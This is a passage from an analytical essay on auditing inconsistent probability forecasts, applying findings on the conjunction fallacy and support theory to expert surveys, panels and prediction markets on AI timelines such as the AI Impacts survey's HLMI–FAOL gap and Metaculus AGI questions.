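| Linda: choose one description to bet on, for $10 | 56% |
| Linda: ratings by graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |
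| Heart attacks: percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Heart attacks: also ask what percentage are over 55 | 31% |
| Heart attacks: "how many of the 100 participants" | 25% |
| Heart attacks: numbers out of 100, and also ask how many are over 55 | 11% |

The reply about meaning explains only some of the effect. A bet on a plain bank teller wins whenever a bet on a feminist bank teller does, so the 56% can't defend their choice by pointing to the word "probable". Costello and Watts reviewed later studies with better controls and put the rate at between 10% and 50%. They argue that the 85% was artificially high and that noise would produce a rate below 50%. Crupi and Tentori (2016) criticize their claim that noise can explain the well-known biases.

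The argument matters for an audit because it concerns whether coherent beliefs lie beneath the contradictory answers. Tversky and Kahneman disagree with the statistician Dennis Lindley's opinion, which they quote, that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". If Lindley is right, an auditor can hope to correct for noise and recover what the forecaster really thinks, but there may be no single set of beliefs to recover if Tversky and Kahneman are right.

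Even a well-understood fallacy doesn't show which answer is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman conclude only that people overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate events that don't, or both. The forecasters in Istanbul who read about Poland may have estimated too high because the story was persuasive. Or the others may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer question reminded people of something relevant.

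### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Derek Koehler generalized these findings in *Support Theory* (1994). According to support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more likely when the description unpacks it by listing the ways it could happen. For example, people give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident".

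Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and randomly gave each physician one of four outcomes to judge. The average answers were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
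- 69% for living longer than that

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the answers add up to 164%. When medical students judged only two outcomes for the same patient, they gave a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%.

The noise model also predicts a total of 100% for two outcomes and more for four, but it doesn't fit the sizes of the physicians' answers. With four outcomes, the model gives a total of 1 + 2d, so a total of 164% requires a d of 0.32. No average answer could then be below 32%, but the physicians' averages included 14% and 26%. Even at the lower end of the study's 95% confidence interval, a total of 134%, no average should be below 17%, which is still above the 14% observed. With about 13 physicians per outcome, these numbers are rough, but equal noise in every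 answer probably doesn't fully explain the results.

Another experiment shows that adding entries to a list can change the forecasts for those already on it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest got the same list with three more diagnoses. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together averaged 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Each doctor's answers had to add up to 100%, so an auditor could find the contradiction only by comparing the two groups.

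One could object that doctors reasonably take a question about a diagnosis as a hint that it is plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes, and that such a hint should also have pushed the two-outcome total above 100%.

Unpacking doesn't always raise probabilities, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that it does. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing untypical ones lowered the probability. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail could make an event seem less likely because it made the description harder to take in. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*,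 describe conditions in which the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100%. If a list of AI milestones gets a higher total probability than one broad question, an auditor therefore can't assume that the error is in the list.

### Contradictions that nobody believes

Sometimes every forecaster is coherent and the contradiction comes from summarizing their answers, usually with medians. Suppose a person thinks three futures are equally likely. The milestones in the table are two AI systems, one more capable than the other, and the numbers are years from now.

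| | Weaker system | Stronger system | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Future 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Future 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The median dates are six years apart, but the median time between the systems is two years. Both figures correctly summarize the same beliefs. Means don't have this problem, since the difference between the mean dates (7 minus 4) equals the mean time between the systems (3 years). The use of medians may partly explain a mismatch on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the gap between the dates for two AI milestones was much longer than the answer to a direct question about that gap.

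Medians can also create contradictions when they combine forecasts from several people, even if none of them made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each give one of three companies a 60% chance of being first to achieve A and the other two 20% each, but each picks a different favorite. Every company then gets one 60% and two 20%s, so its median is 20%. The three medians add up to only 60%. At those odds, a bettor could buy a ticket on each company that pays a third of a dollar if that company is first, and guarantee a profit of 13 cents per dollar staked. That is more than twice the profit against the forecaster who gave 30% for A and 42% for B.

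Averages of the same forecasts would be coherent, at 33⅓% for each company, because each forecaster's numbers come from a probability distribution and an average of distributions is also a distribution. But the averages can contradict each other if the panel also averages conditional forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives A an 80% chance and B a 90% chance if A happens, which makes 72% for both. Another gives 20% and 10%, which makes 2%. The averages are 50% for A, 50% for B given A, and 37% for both, but the first two imply 25% for both.

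If the same people answered both questions and each put B no higher than A, the median for B would also be no higher than the median for A, so taking medians can't create a contradiction like the one between A and B. The contradiction can easily arise when different people answer each question. For example, sceptics might give A 30% and B 15%, while optimists might give A 60% and B 42%. If only the sceptics answer the question about A and only the optimists answer the question about B, the medians are 30% for A and 42% for B.

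### Which tests to run first

An auditor can test the possible causes in order, ideally starting with the tests that could show the forecasts don't contradict each other, because the later tests are hard to interpret until the auditor knows whether they do.

1. Do the questions mean the same thing to the forecasters as to the auditor? Tversky and Kahneman had a good way to check. People had told them that the tennis champion Björn Borg was likelier to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. They showed other people sequences of won and lost sets and asked which predictions each sequence would fulfill. Nearly everyone gave the logical answers, so odd readings of the words couldn't explain the result. An AI survey could do the same with short descriptions of futures. If AI could do every job but the law still required human judges, would B have happened? Questions like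 this matter for the gap in expert surveys between forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and of the full automation of labor.

2. Did the same people answer both questions? If so, the auditor should look for contradictions within each person's answers before comparing medians. If not, the groups may simply disagree about AI, unless the survey assigned people to the questions at random. Even then, small groups can differ by chance.

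3. Does the gap survive when the forecasters answer again? If repeated answers to one question vary by 15 points, a single gap of 12 points means little. If they vary by two, it needs another explanation. Averaging repeated answers removes only the part of the noise that goes both ways. The forecaster with 18%, 26% and 34% would still have an excess of 10 points after a thousand repetitions.

4. Do the contradictions lean the same way across many sets of questions? Balanced sums are best for this, because equal noise makes them positive about as often as negative. If 17 of 20 unrelated sets came out positive, that would happen by chance only about once in 800 audits. The sets should include subjects other than AI. A forecaster who shows the same lean on elections and the weather has a habit of judgment, which tells us little about their view of AI.

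5. Does changing the wording change the answers? If the auditor gives each wording to a random half of the forecasters, a difference larger than chance must come from the wording. This establishes a framing effect and measures its size, but it doesn't show which wording produced the better forecasts. Redelmeier and colleagues could say more about the man with the heart attack, because medical studies had recorded how often such patients live or die. All four groups of physicians had overestimated the outcome they judged. Nobody has a record like that for the full automation of labor.

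## Contradictions in expert surveys on AI

Researchers who took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that seem almost the same. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the two later waves. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, up from 738 in 2022.

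The two milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude advantages that come from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and concern what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116.

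### From answers to dates

Each of these questions went to a random subset of the respondents. After cleaning the data, Grace and colleagues had 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. They also split the respondents at random between two wordings, and each person kept the same wording throughout. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which later surveys repeated to stay comparable. Because the questions were assigned at random, the groups should hold the same views on average, and a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

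Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. For each year, they then took the mean of everyone's probabilities, and the published date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but whose fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecasts hardly changed.

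Grace and colleagues also checked the survey's answers for consistency and removed 555 answers, from 206 people, in which the probability fell as the deadline moved later. About one respondent in 13 gave at least one such answer. Some of them had probably misread the question, because they gave other answers that added up to exactly 100%, as if they were dividing the probability among three separate periods. Any contradictions left in the published results are therefore between different questions.

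### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in all three waves.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Adamczewski also published the raw answers from 2023, which nobody has fitted to a curve.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
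| Years until a 10% chance (median) | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance (median) | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance (median) | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (mean) | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Chance within 20 years (mean) | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance within 40 years for HLMI, 50 for FAOL (mean) | 54.6% | 24.7% |

Respondents gave HLMI a mean probability of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. The mean for FAOL within 50 years was still lower than the mean for HLMI within 20. These are plain averages of respondents' answers, so neither curve fitting nor the arithmetic of medians can explain the gap. Chance can't explain the 22-point gap at 20 years either, because the difference between random groups of these sizes would have a standard error of about three points even if answers were spread as widely as possible.

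If HLMI implies FAOL, the two averages contradict each other. A bettor who split a dollar equally between the two tickets could guarantee a profit of about 11 cents, compared with 6 cents against the forecaster who gave 30% for office work and 42% for every occupation. However, the averages come from different random groups, so they show that researchers' forecasts depend heavily on which question they were asked, not that any one researcher holds both views.

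### Does HLMI imply FAOL?

An occupation seems to be a set of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything an electrician or a judge does, and FAOL has arrived. FAOL's definition is easier to meet because it requires only that people could build the machines, and it leaves out tasks that nobody does for a living. If the two milestones arrive at different times, FAOL should come first.

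The implication can fail if a whole job costs more than the sum of its tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each costing $10 when a person does it and $9 when a machine does. If passing the work from one machine to the next costs $2, the nine handovers bring the machines' total to $108, compared with $100 for the person. The machines are then more expensive for the whole job even though they are cheaper at every task. But someone who took "every task" literally would count the handovers as tasks too. It also seems very unlikely that such a problem would last 69 years when the machines are better than people at everything, including engineering.

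Respondents might also think that some jobs need a human whatever machines can do. Both questions told them to ignore this, but they may not have. The survey offers some evidence on this, because it asked the FAOL group to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Arts, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39. The AI researchers mostly named jobs similar to their own, where customers care little whether a person did the work.

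Grace and colleagues conclude that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to mean that FAOL is close. That seems right, so forecasts that put the two 69 years apart are very hard to defend as a coherent view of the future.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Its answers are therefore conditional forecasts, and the rule for conditional forecasts shows roughly how much of the contradiction the instruction could explain. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL within 20 years must be at least 34.7% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. The FAOL forecast of 12.3% meets this condition only if the chance of no disruption is at most 35%.

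Respondents would therefore have to give at least a 65% chance to a war or other disaster disrupting science within 20 years. By the same calculation, the ten-year answers would require a 67% chance of disruption within ten years. That makes no sense, because disruption can't be less likely over a longer period. The instruction might explain a few percentage points of the gap, but not most of it.

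The questions that came before FAOL are a better candidate explanation. Respondents first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave a forecast for it too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL, whereas people asked about "every task" may never have thought of one.

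If this is the cause, we still can't tell which group made the mistake. FAOL can't arrive before machines can do the last job, so thinking about that job is a sensible way to answer. But doing so could also make people focus on one job and overestimate how hard it is to automate.

However, the preceding questions can't be the whole explanation. In the survey's chart of milestones, the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the one for HLMI. A machine that does every task better than people could operate on patients and do AI research, so the forecast for either occupation alone also contradicts the one for HLMI. Respondents gave these forecasts before they had named a last job.

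The remaining explanation is the wording of the questions. The 39 specific tasks elsewhere in the survey include folding laundry and writing a school history essay. "Every task" may suggest a long list of short, well-defined tasks like these, while "surgeon" suggests years of training and responsibility for patients. If so, respondents who got the HLMI question were answering an easier question than the one its definition describes.

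An experiment could separate these causes by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions, asking others about HLMI after those questions, and giving the instruction to a random half of each group. Grace and colleagues haven't done this and say they don't know what accounts for the gap. I suspect the wording and the preceding questions explain most of it.

The survey also produced a third estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would need another ten at the same pace. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This estimate is probably too long for the areas it covers, because most respondents said progress had sped up. It is also weak evidence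 about HLMI, since an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do every task.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The second large gap in the survey is a framing effect. Respondents who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so the gap doesn't depend on what counts as a task or whether one milestone implies another.

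The contradiction also appears in the raw answers. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

In all three waves, naming probabilities led to later forecasts than naming years. In Adamczewski's example of retail salespeople, the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. About 85% of those who named years expected the chance to reach 50% by then.

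Noise that pulls answers towards 50% doesn't easily explain this, because it wouldn't move a forecast of exactly 50%. One possible explanation is that when people are asked when the chance will reach 90%, they may assume that it will. They could answer "never", and some did, but the wording doesn't prompt them to. Another is that people who are given a list of 10, 20 and 50 years may assume these are reasonable periods to consider and spread their probability across them. Both explanations are guesses, and neither shows which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

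### The case for pooling

Grace and colleagues combine the two wordings in every date they publish, but they keep HLMI and FAOL separate. Adamczewski combines these too, treating them as two versions of one question and giving them equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

His main argument is that most readers hear about the HLMI date, 2047, and never about the FAOL date, 2116, although publishing both was supposed to show how uncertain experts are. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that report a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six give only the HLMI date, and one gives both. A single pooled forecast would at least include the answers that readers currently miss.

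One could object that 2073 isn't anybody's forecast, since respondents asked about tasks (the HLMI group) mostly gave earlier dates and those asked about occupations mostly gave later ones. If the HLMI group misunderstood "every task", the average includes half of their mistake. The weights are also arbitrary, since the same method would produce a later date for a survey with two questions about occupations and one about tasks.

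Adamczewski anticipates a version of this objection, writing that purists might say expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", rather than that experts disagree. He replies that anyone who refuses to pool for this reason should also separate the respondents who named years from those who named probabilities, which Grace and colleagues don't do. This is a good reply to Grace and colleagues, but it is an equally good argument for publishing all four results.

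He is only moderately confident that pooling the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He also recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. Someone who needs one forecast for a model or a budget could reasonably use his. For an audit, though, pooling hides the most informative result in the survey, which is the gap between the questions.

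### What has happened since 2023

No newer wave of the survey seems to have appeared, although AI Impacts was planning more when Adamczewski wrote in 2024. We can still compare the 2023 forecasts with what has happened since.

One task was to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, chosen from a list like the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The survey's chart places this later than HLMI, so respondents didn't give it a 50% chance until after 2047. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

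A strict judge might not count the proof because, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. Even so, AI came very close to this milestone within about three years, whereas the combined forecast had put it more than two decades away.

This result favors the wording that produces earlier dates. When a milestone arrives sooner than both groups expected, the group that named years will usually have been closer. But the result may not generalize, because the milestones AI has already met include those that came early and exclude those that will come late. A fair comparison would score both wordings on every milestone at a date fixed in advance, including the milestones AI had failed to meet by then.

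The earlier surveys are also a reason for caution. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to achieve 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey later than respondents in 2016 had expected. If the newer forecasts were better informed, the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about many of these tasks.

We also can't tell from the proof whether 2047 or 2116 is closer to the truth. It makes long delays in mathematics and science look less likely, which matters because many respondents expected jobs in these fields to be among the last automated. But automating surgery or house wiring also requires machines that can do skilled manual work, and a proof provides little evidence about progress on those machines.

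### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month since 2025. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress.

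*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the survey's first waves, originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

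A forecast of the share of a panel that will choose a scenario is not a probability that the scenario will happen. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That expert should forecast a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. An expert who holds the same view of the panel but forecasts a 23% share gives rapid progress a chance of only about 4%.

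Even the best answer depends on how the institute scores the question. This expert should answer 36% if the institute penalizes the squared error, but 20%, the share in the more likely case, if it penalizes the absolute error. The institute uses squared errors, but as titotal says, few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others answered a different question from the one asked.

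The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while anyone can count votes. Titotal accepts that some questions should have answers that can be scored, but would also ask experts directly how likely they think each scenario is.

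A mislabeled number like this one can lead an auditor to find a contradiction where none exists. If the expert in the example also gave rapid progress a 4% chance in another survey, an auditor who mistook the 23% for a probability would find a 19-point gap, even though the expert's answers were consistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its spring 2026 timeline question by asking directly for the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of agreement. If agreement happens, the median superforecaster gave even odds that it comes by 2047, and the median expert gave even odds that it comes by 2050.

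These dates appear to conflict with the ones for HLMI. AGI here covers only non-physical occupations and may cost up to five times as much as human labor, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. Yet a person with the median expert's views would give AGI an unconditional chance of only 40% by 2050, while the 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI is 50% by 2047.

An auditor can't use this as a contradiction, because different people answered the two questions, two and a half years apart. The AGI question also requires that the system be on sale and that most panelists agree it qualifies, while the HLMI question assumes that nothing disrupts science. A footnote in the institute's post defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

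The institute says it is testing how wording and survey design affect answers within LEAP. Its post on the spring 2026 wave doesn't include results from such tests, so they can't yet be compared with the experiments in the AI Impacts survey.

### An audit that changed little

The Forecasting Research Institute tried its own consistency audit in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast economic growth separately for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then once more without assuming any of these.

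The three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, so a forecast that doesn't assume a particular scenario has to lie between the lowest and highest of the three that do. The researchers invited experts and superforecasters, but not members of the public, to revise forecasts that broke this rule or looked odd in other ways. They then left out the forecasts that still broke the rule.

For growth in 2030, the audit removed 106 of the 401 members of the public and 8 of the 121 experts. The combined forecasts barely changed. The economists' median forecast stayed at 2.5% overall and fell from 3.5% to 3.3% with rapid progress.

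Other forecasts shifted slightly in the opposite direction. AI experts' median forecast for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, assuming rapid progress, fell from 55% to 54%, which implies a slightly larger effect of AI. If incoherent participants had been consistently more excited about AI, removing or correcting their forecasts should have made all the combined forecasts more cautious. In this survey, an incoherent forecast was probably a sign that someone had made a mistake, and it provided very little evidence of whether they were optimistic or pessimistic.

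That study also changed the scenario question, asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The average for rapid progress was 14% among economists and 16% among AI experts, well below LEAP's 23%. The new wording may have lowered these averages, and so may the choice of respondents. When LEAP panelists took a shortened version of the same survey in February 2026, their median expert gave rapid progress 20%, compared with 10% in the main study.

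### Errors that an audit would miss

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022. Superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. As Grace and colleagues summarize the results, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, even though the groups had read each other's arguments. The two groups can't both be right, but neither contradicted itself.

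Karger and colleagues also found a framing effect among college graduates outside the tournament. Their estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds. This shows that most of these people had no stable opinion about such small probabilities, but it leaves open whether the risk is large or small.

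The AI Impacts survey contains a much smaller contradiction of this kind. One group estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and 47% of them put it at 10% or more. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. This narrower event should be less likely, but 51% put it at 10% or more. The added cause may have made the scenario more persuasive, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the four-point difference could also be due to chance.

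Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on questions that have since come due. A consistency audit in 2022 would probably not have found this. Suppose a forecaster starts with the right probabilities for every AI milestone, then delays all AI progress by ten years in each possible future. Harder milestones still come after easier ones, and later deadlines still have higher probabilities. The delayed forecasts pass every consistency check because they come from a single probability distribution.

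An audit can detect forecasts that are too late by different amounts. If a forecaster predicts the automation of surgeons 30 years too late and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ten years too late, the date for surgeons may fall after the date for HLMI, as it did in the AI Impacts survey. An auditor would see the conflict but could easily conclude that the HLMI forecast was too early, when both were too late.

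Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since the tournament, at least on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the LEAP wave of late 2025, when AI benchmark scores outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Someone who had predicted 3.4 hours for December could have been entirely coherent, so showing that progress was running ahead of the forecast took a new measurement rather than a consistency check.

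## Contradictions on forecasting platforms and markets

Unlike survey respondents, people on a forecasting platform can see the current forecasts and change their own at any time. Even so, an apparent contradiction between three questions about AI has lasted for years on Metaculus. People there submit probability distributions, which the platform combines into a community forecast, and a scoring system rewards accuracy.

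*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post probably from around the start of 2024, compares three Metaculus questions. The community's median date was 14 April 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and 26 January 2031 for the first general AI, about 57 months later. On a separate question, the community predicted that only 26 months would pass between weak AI and the first superintelligent AI.

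### Three milestones

The weak AI question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize
- score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages
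- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The full version, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to expose it as a machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and control a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions.

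The third question is casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). The forum post confirmed that it used the same definition of strong AI as the general AI question, but not which definition of weak AI it used. If both definitions match, the 57 months and the 26 months are forecasts of the same period. If forecasters went by the word "superintelligent" in the title and imagined something far beyond general AI, the conflict gets worse, because the larger advance would take less time. But they may also have imagined a superintelligence that can't do physical tasks. It could arrive before any robot can build the Ferrari, in which case the forecasts wouldn't conflict.

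### What the medians allow

One commenter on the post pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. A better test uses the rest of the distribution. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave weak AI a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029, and gave the gap between weak and general AI a 50% chance of lasting 28.1 months or less. The chance that both come true is at least 75% + 50% − 100% = 25%. If both do, and the questions' definitions match, general AI arrives by early March 2032, so its chance of arriving by then must be at least 25%. Metaculus's median date for general AI was 8 November 2030, which puts that chance at more than 50%, so the forecasts pass this test.

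The other combinations of quartiles from the three questions also pass. For the original example, only the medians are known, and the same sum gives 50% + 50% − 100% = 0%, which imposes no constraint. So 57 and 26 months don't prove a contradiction.

The difference between two mean dates equals the mean gap between them, which is not generally true of medians, but comparing means might reverse the conflict. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a median gap of 30 months, with a 25% chance of more than 120 months and a 12% chance of more than 600. Even if every part of that distribution took its lowest possible value, the mean would be about 98 months, well above the 57 months between the median dates. An auditor who compared means could conclude that forecasters on the gap question expected slower progress after weak AI than forecasters on the date questions did, the opposite of what the medians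 suggest.

### Who answered, and when

The commenters also suggested that different people had answered each question and that some had forgotten to update their forecasts. The size of the discrepancy has changed a lot since the post.

| When | Months between the median dates | Answer to the gap question | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | 57 | 26 | 31 |
| November and December 2024 | 61 | 42 | 19 |
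| October 2025 | 68 | 33 | 35 |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 | 28 | 10 |

In the second half of 2026, 357 people had answered the gap question, compared with about 1,800 for weak AI and 1,900 for general AI, so at most a fifth of the people who forecast either date had also forecast the gap. The smaller group may have had different views from the larger groups.

Outdated answers probably matter too. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the general AI date moved 31 months earlier, while the gap answer fell by less than five months and only 25 people joined that question. The discrepancy shrank mainly because the general AI date moved, not because people reconciled their answers. The gap forecasters weren't necessarily careless, since they may have expected a short gap all along and the others may have gradually come to agree.

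Another commenter suspected that traders had missed an arbitrage opportunity, but Metaculus has no trading, so nobody can profit from the conflict. A forecaster who notices it can correct only their own answers, and the community forecast still includes everyone else's.

### Checking other AI questions

Several Metaculus forecasts from the second half of 2026 pass simple consistency checks. The community gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. The first event implies the second, so the second probability has to be at least as high. The community also gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. If a group can't be both, these forecasts leave 2% for universities, charities and everyone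 else.

A pair of forecasts from October 2025 is less consistent. The question by casens has a sister question about the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. A superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions too, so an oracle should arrive no later. The medians fit this, at 22 months after weak AI for the oracle and 33 for the superintelligent AI. But the upper quartiles are in the wrong order, because the community gave the superintelligent AI a 75% chance of arriving within 135 months and the oracle a 75% chance only within 159. The violation is probably only a couple of percentage points, and again different people answered the two questions.

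Prediction markets ask similar questions. Kalshi and Polymarket take real money, while Manifold uses play money. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed these prices in April 2026 for contracts that pay out if OpenAI announces AGI by a deadline:

| Deadline | Price |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 44% |

Later deadlines have higher prices, as they should. The prices imply that in each year from 2027 to 2029, OpenAI has about a 13% chance of announcing AGI if it hasn't already done so. These prices are coherent, but a constant rate could just as well come from a rule of thumb as from a detailed view of the company.

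These contracts can't be checked against Metaculus's forecasts, because OpenAI could announce AGI without building a robot that assembles Ferraris, and another company could build one first. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Those forecasts can't be checked against each other either, because OpenAI announcing AGI and AGI arriving are different events.

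Even two questions with the same criteria can be hard to compare. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question, but its price implies a mean date, while Metaculus reports a median. The Manifold mean was 2036 in April 2026, and the Metaculus median was February 2033 in June. The Metaculus mean must be later than its median, because a quarter of the distribution falls after the middle of 2041 and the early dates can't be spread as widely without lying in the past.

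Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* gives contradictory probabilities for when a fast take-off will happen, meaning that AI goes from AGI to superintelligence and transforms society within six months. In February 2026, "before 2030" stood at 20% and "after 2030 / never" at 84%, a total of 104%. These outcomes exclude each other, and neither seems to cover 2030 itself, so they should add up to at most 100%. In March 2025, they stood at 42% and 76%, a total of 118%. In 2026, the market also broke the rule that an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. It had "before 2025" at 1.3% and "before 2026" at 1.2%, although both dates had passed.

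The market involved only a couple of thousand units of play money, so the most likely explanation for these prices is that nobody bothered to correct them. They are not evidence that Manifold's traders share a confused view of AI take-off.

### How much traders correct

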